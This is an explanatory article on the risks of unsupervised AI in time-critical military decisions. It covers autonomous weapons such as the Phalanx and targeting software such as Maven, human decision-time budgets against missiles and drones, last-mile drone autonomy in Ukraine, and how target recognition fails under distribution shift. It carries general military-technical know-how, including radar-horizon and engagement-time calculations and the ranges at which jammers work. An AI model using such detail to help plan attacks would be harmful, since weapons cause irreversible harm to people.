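# Risks of unsupervised AI in fast military decisions

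## What unsupervised military AI is and what its critics fear

Armed forces use automated systems in two ways when they must decide within seconds or minutes. Some weapons find a target and fire at it by themselves, while other systems use software to find targets and a person approves the attack. The debate over unsupervised military AI is about how far machines should take part in both kinds of decision when no person can stop them.

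The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre cannon on US warships, is the plainest case of a weapon that fires by itself. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* fact sheet, it autonomously searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, evaluates and tracks them, opens fire and checks whether it has destroyed them. The Navy first installed it in 1980. On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used one in the Red Sea against a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile of the ship, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). The missile was seconds from impact, according to Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, described the gun as a last-ditch defence and said that a missile skimming the sea may stay hidden until it is well inside the range of the ship's longer-range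 weapons.

The Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir, gathers intelligence from many sensors and marks possible targets. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes a demonstration in which the presenter moves a detection into the targeting process with "left click, right click, left click", after which the software helps to choose a weapon. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that Palantir can automate parts of this process so that a person approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval over a phone or tablet. By January 2026 all the major US combatant commands had Maven, according to Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. The following month the United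 States and Israel went to war with Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the count reached 13,000 within a month.

### Autonomy and supervision

An autonomous weapon system, such as the Phalanx, is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A decision-support system, such as Maven, is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person, in Maven's case an officer at a screen. Decision-support systems date from the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). Early ones used decision trees that people wrote, while current ones learn patterns from data.

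Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who picks the target. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's policy, classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous when a crew sends it after four tanks they have seen, and autonomous when they send it to look for any tank of that type.

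There is less agreement outside the Pentagon. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds that people still use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things. In September 2026, a United Nations expert group did agree by consensus on a description: a combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by its operator. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) argues that this leaves much open. The test is what a system can do, and its parts need only be "operating together", so in a network of sensors and launchers, the parts that make up the weapon may change between attacks. Software that counts as decision support in one attack might be a component of an autonomous weapon in the next.

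A second set of terms describes the human's role. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without human approval or supervision.

Autonomy is also separate from AI. The Phalanx, designed in the 1970s, fires by itself but follows fixed rules. Maven uses machine learning and, in the arrangement above, waits for a person. Much of the recent criticism concerns systems that combine autonomy with AI, or may soon do so.

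### Supervisors in name only

A person can be in the loop or on it and still be unable to change what happens. With a weapon like the Phalanx, the obstacle is time. The gun fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so it can empty itself in about twenty seconds, and a sailor who saw it turn towards the wrong aircraft would have less than that to stop it. The US directive calls a weapon "operator-supervised" only if its design lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and an off switch that nobody could reach in time would hardly meet that description. The crew makes its real choice earlier, when it decides whether to put the gun in automatic mode.

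For target lists, the obstacle is more often information. A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, an outlet for national security professionals, describes an officer reviewing a list that software has compiled from signals, imagery and records of people's movements. The officer cannot read all the underlying intelligence, especially at the speed of the operation, and can only check whether the targets look roughly as expected. According to the essay, this check catches some errors, including obvious ones that software is bad at noticing, but it cannot show that the machine's reasoning was right.

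The essay's best illustration is a case that did not involve AI. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems, and to satisfy Pentagon rules it hired American "digital escorts" to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts met the requirement for an American in the loop, but they knew less than the engineers, often did not understand what they were entering, and approved almost everything.

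Supervision can also lapse partway through an attack. Ukrainian firms sell modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming cuts the link to its pilot, which Wood and colleagues discuss as "last mile" autonomy. A person chooses to launch the drone and perhaps chooses the target, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is cut.

It therefore makes sense to treat "unsupervised" as a matter of degree. Strictly, a system is unsupervised if no person approves its actions or can stop them before they take effect. A system is close to that if an officer signs off its list without the means to question it, even if the officer formally supervises it. The Cipher Brief essay concludes that a force should slow the system down or narrow its task until review is possible, or else admit that the decision is effectively autonomous and design its controls and lines of responsibility accordingly.

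### From detection to attack

Armed forces call the steps of an attack the kill chain: detect an object, identify it, decide whether and how to attack, engage, and assess the result. They now use AI to some extent in every step, though seldom in all of them at once.

AI is used most routinely for detection. Image-recognition models scan satellite and drone pictures for vehicles, buildings and changes in terrain, while language models search intercepted calls and social media posts. Identification is harder because the software has to determine what an object is, or who a person is, and in effect whether the target is hostile. Drawing on press interviews with intelligence staff, Wood and colleagues describe an Israeli system, Lavender, that scores individuals on factors such as their phone contacts and changes of address, and ranks them by how likely they are to pose a threat.

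At the decision step, the software recommends an action and a person, at least formally, makes the decision. Maven suggests a weapon for each target. The presenter in Truthdig's account said that staff previously had to move detections by hand between "eight or nine systems" to reach the same point.

Machines such as the Phalanx were engaging targets before the current wave of AI, but machine learning is extending this to less predictable settings. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to a fixed target without its operator in an emergency. Centaur, software from the German company Helsing, has flown a Gripen fighter in mock combat against a piloted one, with a human aboard to supervise. The Phalanx also carries out assessment, checking whether its attack worked. AI could take over this task, among others, on the autonomous aircraft that several countries are developing as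 "wingmen" for human pilots.

According to The Cipher Brief essay, software can cut the time for detection and identification to almost nothing, but it cannot do the same for a person's thinking. As a force automates more of the chain, the human decision accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay. Wood and colleagues expect commanders to start seeing the person as a bottleneck and to be tempted to shorten or skip that step.

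### The critics' argument

The case against unsupervised AI in fast decisions has four premises:

1. Some military tasks leave less time than a person needs to decide.
2. AI systems make errors in those tasks that testing did not reveal.
3. The people supervising them catch too few of these errors in time.
4. The errors are irreversible, and they can repeat across many units or provoke an enemy.

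If all four hold, a force that gives such tasks to AI accepts a risk that it can neither measure beforehand nor undo afterwards.

Shortage of time looks like the least controversial of these, but it covers two situations. When a missile is a mile from a ship, its speed determines how long the crew has to respond, but when an army works through a list of buildings, its own commanders largely set the pace. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one roughly every 86 seconds. Many staffs across the force were working in parallel, and some targets were presumably prepared well before the war, so this average doesn't measure how long anyone looked at each target, though it does reflect a pace that somebody chose. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems in Iran largely performed as programmed, while the people behind them may simply have been unable to keep up.

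The fullest statement of the claim about hidden errors is *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). The paper's main concern is brittleness, the sharp drop in performance when an AI system meets conditions outside its training data, including differences that a person would think irrelevant. One example is a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning to pass the European trials can degrade what the system had learned about other places, so that it passes its tests and then fails in the tropics. Because nobody can fully trace how such a model reaches its output, the failure may be hard to spot even as it happens. According to the paper, such problems are already visible in deployed systems, although the examples it works through are mostly hypothetical.

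They also doubt supervisors, who often defer to flawed recommendations when time is short or when it is unclear who has authority to intervene. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the general tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence. In September 2026, months after a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab had drawn attention to AI targeting, witnesses similarly told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

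The last premise concerns scale. A frightened gunner's mistake is limited to one ship, but every copy of a recognition model has the same faults, so units that meet the same conditions may all make the same error. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also describe an armed system that patrols a tense border, mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. Such an unintended engagement, an attack on someone or something the commander did not mean to attack, could start a larger exchange that neither government wanted.

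People from varied backgrounds hold some version of this view. The paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues is the work of AI and neuroscience researchers at Harvard and a strategist at the US Army War College, who writes in a personal capacity. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) urges states to negotiate a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International both sent witnesses to the September hearing. The hearing's official notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists "the erosion of meaningful human control" among the concerns. Some AI developers share part of the worry, including Anthropic, which fell out with the Pentagon partly over fully autonomous weapons.

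Critics also want different things. Many humanitarian campaigners seek a ban, or a rule requiring a person to approve each attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would forbid AI from controlling nuclear launches or commanding human soldiers, and they ask for common testing standards for most other systems.

The argument also fits some systems better than others, which is Wood and colleagues' main complaint about the debate. For a missile that picks its own target within narrow limits, they think the problem is mostly reliability, meaning how often it hits the wrong thing. Software that produces a target list, such as Lavender, may work reliably, yet people may still let it make a judgement they ought to make themselves. Evidence against Lavender is therefore not necessarily evidence against the Phalanx.

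### The defenders' case

Defenders of automation agree that some decisions leave too little time for a person, but they see this as a reason to automate those decisions. If nobody can act before a missile arrives, requiring human approval to fire means the ship will be hit. Defenders can point to the Gravely, whose crew survived. Their argument is stronger for attacks by many missiles or drones at once, since even a quick and well-trained crew can attend to only so many of them.

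Defenders add that people under pressure also kill by mistake. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, because they believed a fighter was attacking them, although the ship's own instruments showed the aircraft climbing. A machine would not have been afraid, though it might have made some other error. Defenders argue that machines should be judged against what real crews do in combat, and that a list of machine failures proves little without the human failures for comparison. The US directive treats risk similarly. It lists human error among the causes of failure, along with coding errors and enemy decoys, and calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which it distinguishes from the perfect safety of never firing.

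Defenders think that people still exercise judgement when nobody approves the individual shot, because they choose the weapon, set its limits, and decide where and when to switch it on. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who are critics, describe the usual view in defence policy as being that testing, training and sound design can replace a person's approval of each attack. A drone that must wait for approval also becomes useless as soon as the enemy jams its radio link.

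Another argument for autonomy is that an enemy may use it, and the American military has heard this argument for a long time. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2012 that the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, was urging the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". The Cipher Brief essay now argues more starkly that if an opponent lets machines run the entire cycle from observation to action, a force that stops for human review is working at a different tempo, and insisting on full human control means losing "before we can control anything".

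The essay's figures come from computer security, where the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. These figures describe attacks on networks, however, and the essay itself calls the case for lethal weapons harder. It also says only that rivals "may not accept the same ceiling".

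Proponents of military AI are more confident than the evidence from actual war warrants. *The First AI-Driven War?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) quotes an interview in which Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, predicted that people would remember Iran as the first large-scale combat operation that AI had made "substantially more productive". Palantir sells the product, and "productive" here seems to refer to the number of targets processed. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Nine months on, the war had not gone the way its opening day suggested. This is evidence against the broad claim that the faster force wins, but not against the narrower claim that only machines can counter some incoming attacks.

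Several analysts fall between the camps. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI sped up the kill chain but argues that analysts must still know when to question its recommendations. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) also says AI has not reduced the need for human judgement. Neither position offers much help to a sailor who has only seconds to decide.

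The two sides might move closer if they could compare how often a machine and a trained crew each attack the wrong target, given the same task and the same few seconds to act, but such comparisons are hard to find. The Cipher Brief essay, though critical of human review, concedes that most autonomous capabilities now in service or under consideration do not yet have the evidence to justify trusting them.

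## How much time a person has to decide

Some of the time between spotting a threat and stopping it goes to machines. A radar must follow an object for several seconds to establish its course, and an interceptor must fly out to meet it. The time budget is what these steps leave for a human decision. For a ship under missile attack:

*time budget = time until the ship must hit the missile − time to detect and track it − flight time of the interceptor*

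The first term depends on how far away the ship's radar can detect the missile, and the curve of the Earth limits that distance. In normal air, the radar horizon in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with both heights in metres.

This illustrative example uses round numbers that don't describe any particular ship or missile. A radar 20 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at 5 metres when the missile is about 27.6 km away. The ship must hit the missile when it is 5 km away. Tracking takes 10 seconds, and the interceptor takes 5.6 seconds to travel the 5 km.

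| | Missile at 300 m/s (just below the speed of sound) | Missile at 850 m/s (about 2.5 times the speed of sound) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fly from 27.6 km to 5 km | 75.5 s | 26.6 s |
| Tracking | − 10 s | − 10 s |
| Interceptor flight | − 5.6 s | − 5.6 s |
| Left for a person | about 60 s | about 11 s |

An officer with a minute to decide can study the radar picture and ask a colleague about a doubtful contact, but one with 11 seconds can do little more than answer yes or no. If four missiles arrive together and one operator has to judge each in turn, a minute leaves about 15 seconds per missile, and 11 seconds leaves under 3. That is the worst case, because an operator may be able to treat four missiles on the same course as one attack and decide once.

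The result depends on the interceptor. The Sea Sparrow, for years NATO's standard missile for defending ships, takes 6 to 25 seconds to reach targets 1.5 to 6.5 km away, according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001). At 5 km it takes roughly 19 seconds. Facing the faster missile, the crew would then have no time to decide, because it would have to fire before it had finished tracking. It could instead let the missile come within 1.5 km, which would restore about 15 seconds for thinking but leave no time for another shot if the first one missed.

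### How long a decision takes

Whether 11 seconds is enough depends on what the person has to do. *Integrated Electronic Warfare Systems aboard the United States Navy 21st Century Warship* (Andrews, Artelt and colleagues, 2009), a student engineering project at the Naval Postgraduate School, roughly estimates that an operator needs 30 seconds on average if the computer gives no help, 8 seconds if it suggests one response, 6 seconds to approve a response that it will then carry out, and 4 seconds if the operator can only veto. Approval could take as long as 12 seconds. The team did not time real operators to get these figures.

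The team assumed that a ship would first detect a missile 8.7 nautical miles (16 km) away, when the missile switched on its radar to find its target. At 0.8 times the speed of sound, the missile would then arrive in 59 seconds. At three times the speed of sound, it would arrive in 16 seconds, so the team set 14 seconds as the longest acceptable response. It then simulated a ship's electronic defences against missiles arriving in twos, fours and sevens. Without a person involved, the response took an average of 4.5 seconds in the lighter attacks and 10.3 in the heaviest. Adding a person who approved each response raised these averages to 11 and 15 seconds, while adding a person who could only veto responses raised them to 9.7 and 11.1. The team therefore recommended a human delay of no more than 8 seconds in lighter attacks, and a veto of about 4 seconds in heavy ones.

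The simulation is weak support for removing people from the decision. It gave identical results for two missiles and for four, and in the heaviest attack an 8-second human delay produced a faster response than a 6-second one, which the team attributed to an outlier. A fuller version that included interceptors averaged 46 seconds with no person involved, far over the limit. In that version about 70 per cent of interceptors hit their targets whether the person took no time or 35 seconds, so the model can't show how much harm a slow decision would do.

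There is also some evidence from combat. After the destroyer USS Carney came home from the Red Sea in 2024, its commander, Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that the crew had "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish to deal with an anti-ship ballistic missile. In that time, the crew had to determine whether the missile was inbound and within reach of the ship's weapons, and then make sure nobody was on deck, according to *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024). The ship engaged Houthi weapons of various kinds 51 times on that deployment.

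Naval specialists had expected software to take over such decisions long before then. Andrews and colleagues quote a 1988 book by D. G. Kiely, which predicted that in major operations there would soon "not be enough time" for men to assess the situation and commit weapons to individual threats. The Carney's crew did have enough time, but its task was narrow. Sensors had already found the missile, the crew had practiced for months, and a ballistic missile rising out of Yemen was very likely to be hostile. Robertson didn't say how many of the nine to 20 seconds people spent thinking. His account shows that trained people can take part in a decision that short, but not how well they would do so among airliners and friendly aircraft.

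### Which deadlines are unavoidable

Close-in weapons have even less time to work. The Phalanx gun reaches only a couple of miles, while supersonic missiles cover half a mile to a mile every second, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*. Such a missile crosses the gun's range in two to four seconds. Kunstmann (2025) describes these guns as "created for automated responses that exceed human reaction times" in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article from a Navy weapons laboratory. Systems that protect tanks by shooting down incoming rockets have the same problem at shorter distances. A rocket travelling at 300 metres a second from a launcher 150 metres away arrives in half a second, when the crew may have only just noticed it.

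Drones are slower, but defenders often engage them late. By October 2026 Ukraine had at least 12 automated machine-gun turrets around Kyiv to shoot at Russian jet-powered drones, and planned eight more. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) describes how they work. Radar tracks the drone, a camera and vision software calculate where it will be, and the gun fires a burst into its path. Assuming the drone flies at 500 km/h and the gun can reach 2 km, the engagement lasts about 14 seconds. A person could give permission to fire in that time, but could hardly aim the gun.

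An intercontinental nuclear missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes perhaps ten minutes. A government warned of an attack must decide within that time only if it intends to launch its own missiles before the attack lands. If it is confident its forces would survive, it can wait and find out whether the warning was real.

In cyber defence, attackers determine how much time defenders have to decide. According to the Cipher Brief essay, the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack is less than a day. Because this is an average, defenders will sometimes have much less time.

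At the other extreme, planned strikes on fixed sites can leave people years to check a target. On the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school was once inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Whatever part software played in choosing the target, people had about a decade to notice the wall.

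| Decision | Time | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a vehicle from a rocket fired 150 m away (calculated) | about 0.5 s | Rocket's speed |
| Gun defence of a ship (Defense Industry Daily) | 2–4 s | Missile's speed, gun's range |
| Ship against ballistic missiles (Nieberg) | 9–20 s | Missile's speed |
| Gun against a jet drone (calculated) | about 14 s | Drone's speed, gun's range |
| Ship against cruise missiles (Andrews and colleagues) | 16–59 s until impact | Missile's speed, moment of detection |
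| Warning of a nuclear attack | about 10–30 min | Flight time, and the policy on when to retaliate |
| Repairing a newly disclosed software flaw (The Cipher Brief) | under a day on average | Attackers' pace |
| Planned strike on a fixed site (Livingstone) | up to years | Attacker's own schedule |

Unlike a building, a mobile launcher on land may fire or drive off within minutes, and a force that strikes slowly on the first day gives the enemy time to scatter. These are real military reasons for haste, but a commander, unlike a gunner with three seconds to decide, can weigh them against the risk of error. A later section covers how long officers spent on each name or building in recent wars.

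Fast weapons can also lead officials to hurry decisions that have little to do with the weapons' speed. In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials in a memo to treat any delay in handling requests for counter-drone equipment as an operational risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that the memo targeted bottlenecks such as radio-frequency permissions and lengthy safety reviews, and was meant to shorten one approval for tested systems from months to days or weeks. A spokesman said the task force in charge would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Bases without defences may well need them quickly, but a drone's speed in flight doesn't affect how long it takes to check that a new weapon is safe.

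### When a drone loses its link

In Ukraine, people often lose control of a weapon because radio contact fails before they run out of time to decide. The typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives that a pilot steers using video from its camera. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and American and Ukrainian manufacturers, reports that Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment to drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones. Even a working link may delay the signal by two or three seconds, in which a truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

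Nobody can approve or recall an attack without the link, so someone has to decide beforehand what the drone will do if the link is lost. It can abort, which usually means it falls to the ground and the attack fails, or it can finish the attack alone. One widely used guidance system, the VGI-9, can also hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area and the pilot regains control. This helps when the jammer is along the route, but not when it is beside the target.

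A drone needs a "last mile" module, which automates terminal guidance, to finish an attack without its pilot. The pilot finds a vehicle on the screen and flips a switch. In the version CSIS saw from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm then follows the vehicle while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the vehicle's outline. If the pilot locks on before the drone enters the jammed area, jamming the pilot's link no longer stops the attack.

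At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone takes about 11 seconds to cross 300 metres of jamming. The unsupervised stretch grows with the lock-on distance. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025) reported that The Fourth Law's computer took over for the last 500 metres. DroneXL (2026) described a drone with the company's technology that locks on from up to 1,000 metres, about 36 seconds away at the same speed, and completes the attack even after losing contact entirely. A longer range defeats more jammers, but the pilot chooses the target from a smaller, less detailed image, and there is more time after the choice for an ambulance to pull up or a soldier to surrender.

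DroneXL stresses that a human still finds the target and commits to the strike, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the US directive. This fairly describes who made the decision, but for those last 11 or 36 seconds no one can recall the drone, any more than they could an artillery shell. Unlike a shell, the drone is still steering, and its tracker might slip from one vehicle to another.

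A pilot can keep control of a drone despite jamming if the two are linked by a fibre-optic cable, which gives off no radio signal for an enemy to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it does not suit every mission. Still, its wide use shows that jamming alone doesn't force an army to do without the pilot.

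### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The best-known hit rates come from CSIS, which reports that about 10 to 20 per cent of drone strikes succeed when a pilot steers all the way, compared with about 70 to 80 per cent with automated navigation. CSIS describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, which is correct only if the manual rate is about 20 per cent. It also reports that very skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent by hand, so the improvement over their rate would be closer to a doubling.

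A smaller sample from combat shows a lower hit rate. In trials of The Fourth Law's module, all of the first ten drones hit their targets, according to RBC-Ukraine, but when a front-line brigade used the module in combat, a pilot said that only about half of the first 20 strikes succeeded. With so few strikes, ten hits would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. A pilot from another brigade told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" that coped badly with vehicles on rough ground. The software has probably improved since those early strikes, but most of the higher figures come from people who make or buy it.

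None of these figures measures the mistakes critics fear. A strike counts as a success if the drone reaches roughly what the pilot marked, even if that was the wrong van. The hit rates are good evidence that terminal guidance defeats jamming, but how often it kills the wrong people is still unknown.

Ukraine has moved quickly to put AI guidance on more of its drones. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025, or about a million (Breaking Defense, 2025). In September 2025 The Fourth Law and a large drone manufacturer, Vyriy, announced mass production of such drones, and The Fourth Law's founder expected most front-line drones to have similar systems within six to nine months,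 according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Another model with The Fourth Law's module gained official approval in April 2026, which made large orders possible (Smith, 2026, *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*).

By July 2026 the technology was widespread. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that short-range FPV drones got it on a large scale first, in 2025, and that fixed-wing "middle strike" drones followed in 2026. Since the spring, the middle-strike drones have been attacking Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front. Ukraine builds tens of thousands of them a year, and millions of FPV drones. It is less clear whether most front-line drones now have terminal guidance, as the founder predicted, and the National Guard's turn to cables suggests that some units dealt with jamming in another way. Even a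 modest share would mean a great many attacks, because drones carry out more than 95 per cent of battlefield strikes, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, cited in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026).

Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a Norwegian report from June, found that pilots still steer the drones by hand up to the target, and judged that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable for the military. Long-range drones are somewhat more autonomous. Ukraine's defence ministry says that they navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, then switch to autonomous control for the final approach and use live video to identify military equipment, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). In that case the software may be helping to pick the exact object the drone hits,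 and the person decides much earlier.

### Does speed force people out?

The argument that people are too slow to supervise AI holds for the shortest deadlines, such as the two to four seconds available to a ship's gun defence. With 11 seconds, a person could approve an attack if approval takes 6 seconds, as Andrews and colleagues estimate, but not if it takes 12, their figure for a slow response. With a minute, a person has time to decide even without a computer's help.

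Beyond that, advocates need a reason other than speed. For the FPV drone, the reason is the difficulty with the radio link. For a list of buildings, it is the commander's wish to strike many of them quickly. A day is enough to review a repair to a software flaw if somebody is on duty. The tracker behind The Cipher Brief's figures projects that the average will fall to an hour by the end of 2026 and to a minute by 2028, which would rule out most human review. However, the projection is extrapolated from a few years of data, and an administrator can usually undo a bad repair.

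Critics reply that the shortage of time is partly the result of automation. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that when one military speeds up its decisions, its rivals feel pressure to do the same, which leaves both sides less time for human judgement. Garcia worries most about nuclear crises, in which leaders might authorise a response before they understand what is happening. The mechanism is plausible, but Garcia offers no figures for how much AI has already shortened decision times. The argument also doesn't apply to sea-skimming missiles, whose speed doesn't depend on automation.

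AI could also give people more time by detecting threats earlier. In the worked example, if better software cut tracking from 10 seconds to 2, the time to decide against the faster missile would rise from 11 seconds to 19. That is a large gain for an officer deciding whether to fire, but software alone could add at most the 10 seconds that tracking takes, because the missile is below the horizon before then. Putting the radar on an aircraft would add far more time. At 3,000 metres, the radar's horizon for the same missile would be about 235 km, which would leave more than four minutes, provided that the missile came from that far away and the radar could distinguish it from the waves.

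This has been harder in practice than the geometry suggests. Andrews and colleagues found in 2009 that linking the sensors of many ships and aircraft had done "remarkably little" to reveal cruise missiles before the missiles switched on their own radars. Software that combines faint signals from many sensors has improved much since then and may do better, but it would depend on communications that an enemy will try to cut. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reported in October that Starlink disruptions were putting Ukraine's recent gains in air defence at risk.

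Earlier detection gives a person more time to decide only if the force chooses to use it that way. A captain with eight extra seconds could spend them checking the target, or could fire sooner and leave time for a second interceptor. Some proposals would reserve a minimum period for the human decision in advance.

How much time a person can take to decide depends on whether the force faces a deadline or a race against an opponent. A missile's arrival time doesn't depend on how fast the officer decides, so the officer can use every second that AI saves on detection, and deciding in 5 seconds may be no better than deciding in 15. In the kind of race that The Cipher Brief essay describes, any time a person spends thinking is lost, however early the warning came.

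## How target recognition fails and what testing can show

An officer with 11 seconds to decide will mostly rely on the label software gives an object, such as "missile" or "airliner". How useful those seconds are depends on how often the label is wrong and whether anyone can find that out before a war.

### From sensor to label

Researchers were automating the recognition of objects in radar images long before modern neural networks. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path, and it works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic three-stage design to Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. Prescreening discards the parts of a large scene that obviously hold no target and keeps small regions that might. Discrimination removes false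 alarms caused by natural clutter. Classification assigns each remaining object to a category and sometimes identifies its exact model. The later stages cannot recover a target that prescreening discards, such as a camouflaged truck.

Software processes drone video in much the same way, although a single neural network may do every step in one pass. An air-defence radar supplies a track, which is a series of positions over time. Software calculates the object's speed, height and course from the track, compares them with those of known types, and checks any identification signal the aircraft sends.

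The confidence score comes at the end. A typical image classifier produces a raw score for each category it knows, and a formula called softmax converts these into shares that add up to 1:

*confidence in a category = e^(its raw score) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all categories*

Suppose a model has only three categories, tank, truck and bus, and a picture produces raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The formula gives "tank" about 94 per cent. A combine harvester could produce the same scores, and so the same 94 per cent, because the model has no category for harvesters and the shares must still add up to 1. The 94 per cent means that "tank" fits much better than "truck" or "bus", not that the object is 94 per cent likely to be a tank.

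Engineers can bring a model's confidence scores closer to its actual accuracy. They call the scores calibrated if, for example, labels with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. They can adjust a model until this is true on their test data, but it stays true only as long as battlefield conditions resemble those data.

Developers choose a confidence threshold above which the software reports an object. A lower threshold finds more real targets but raises more false alarms. A single figure for "accuracy" therefore does not show what share of targets the software misses or what share of harmless objects it flags.

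### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a system's training data and those it meets in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the objects stay the same, as when a camera blurs, a worn mounting vibrates, or snow covers a tank. A software module that supplies a temperature in Celsius when the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit can also cause this kind of shift. In a label shift, each kind of object looks the same as before but the mix changes, as when an enemy air force stops flying and nearly everything left in the sky is friendly. New equipment adds a category that was absent from the training data, and sometimes the meaning of a category changes, so that an object that used to count as hostile no longer does.

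Radar images are especially sensitive to the angle of view. Zhou and colleagues explain that even a small change in the radar's direction or height relative to a vehicle can alter which parts reflect most strongly. Vehicles of the same type then look less alike, and different types become harder to tell apart. The field's standard dataset is MSTAR, an American collection from the mid-1990s with 14,557 images of ten vehicle types. Recent methods score so highly on it that it is barely useful for ranking them, yet models trained under its standard conditions often do worse when the angle, the vehicle's configuration or the sensor changes. A Chinese dataset from 2026 has 194,324 images of 40 types. It should help with angles and backgrounds, but no dataset can include vehicles that nobody has imaged yet.

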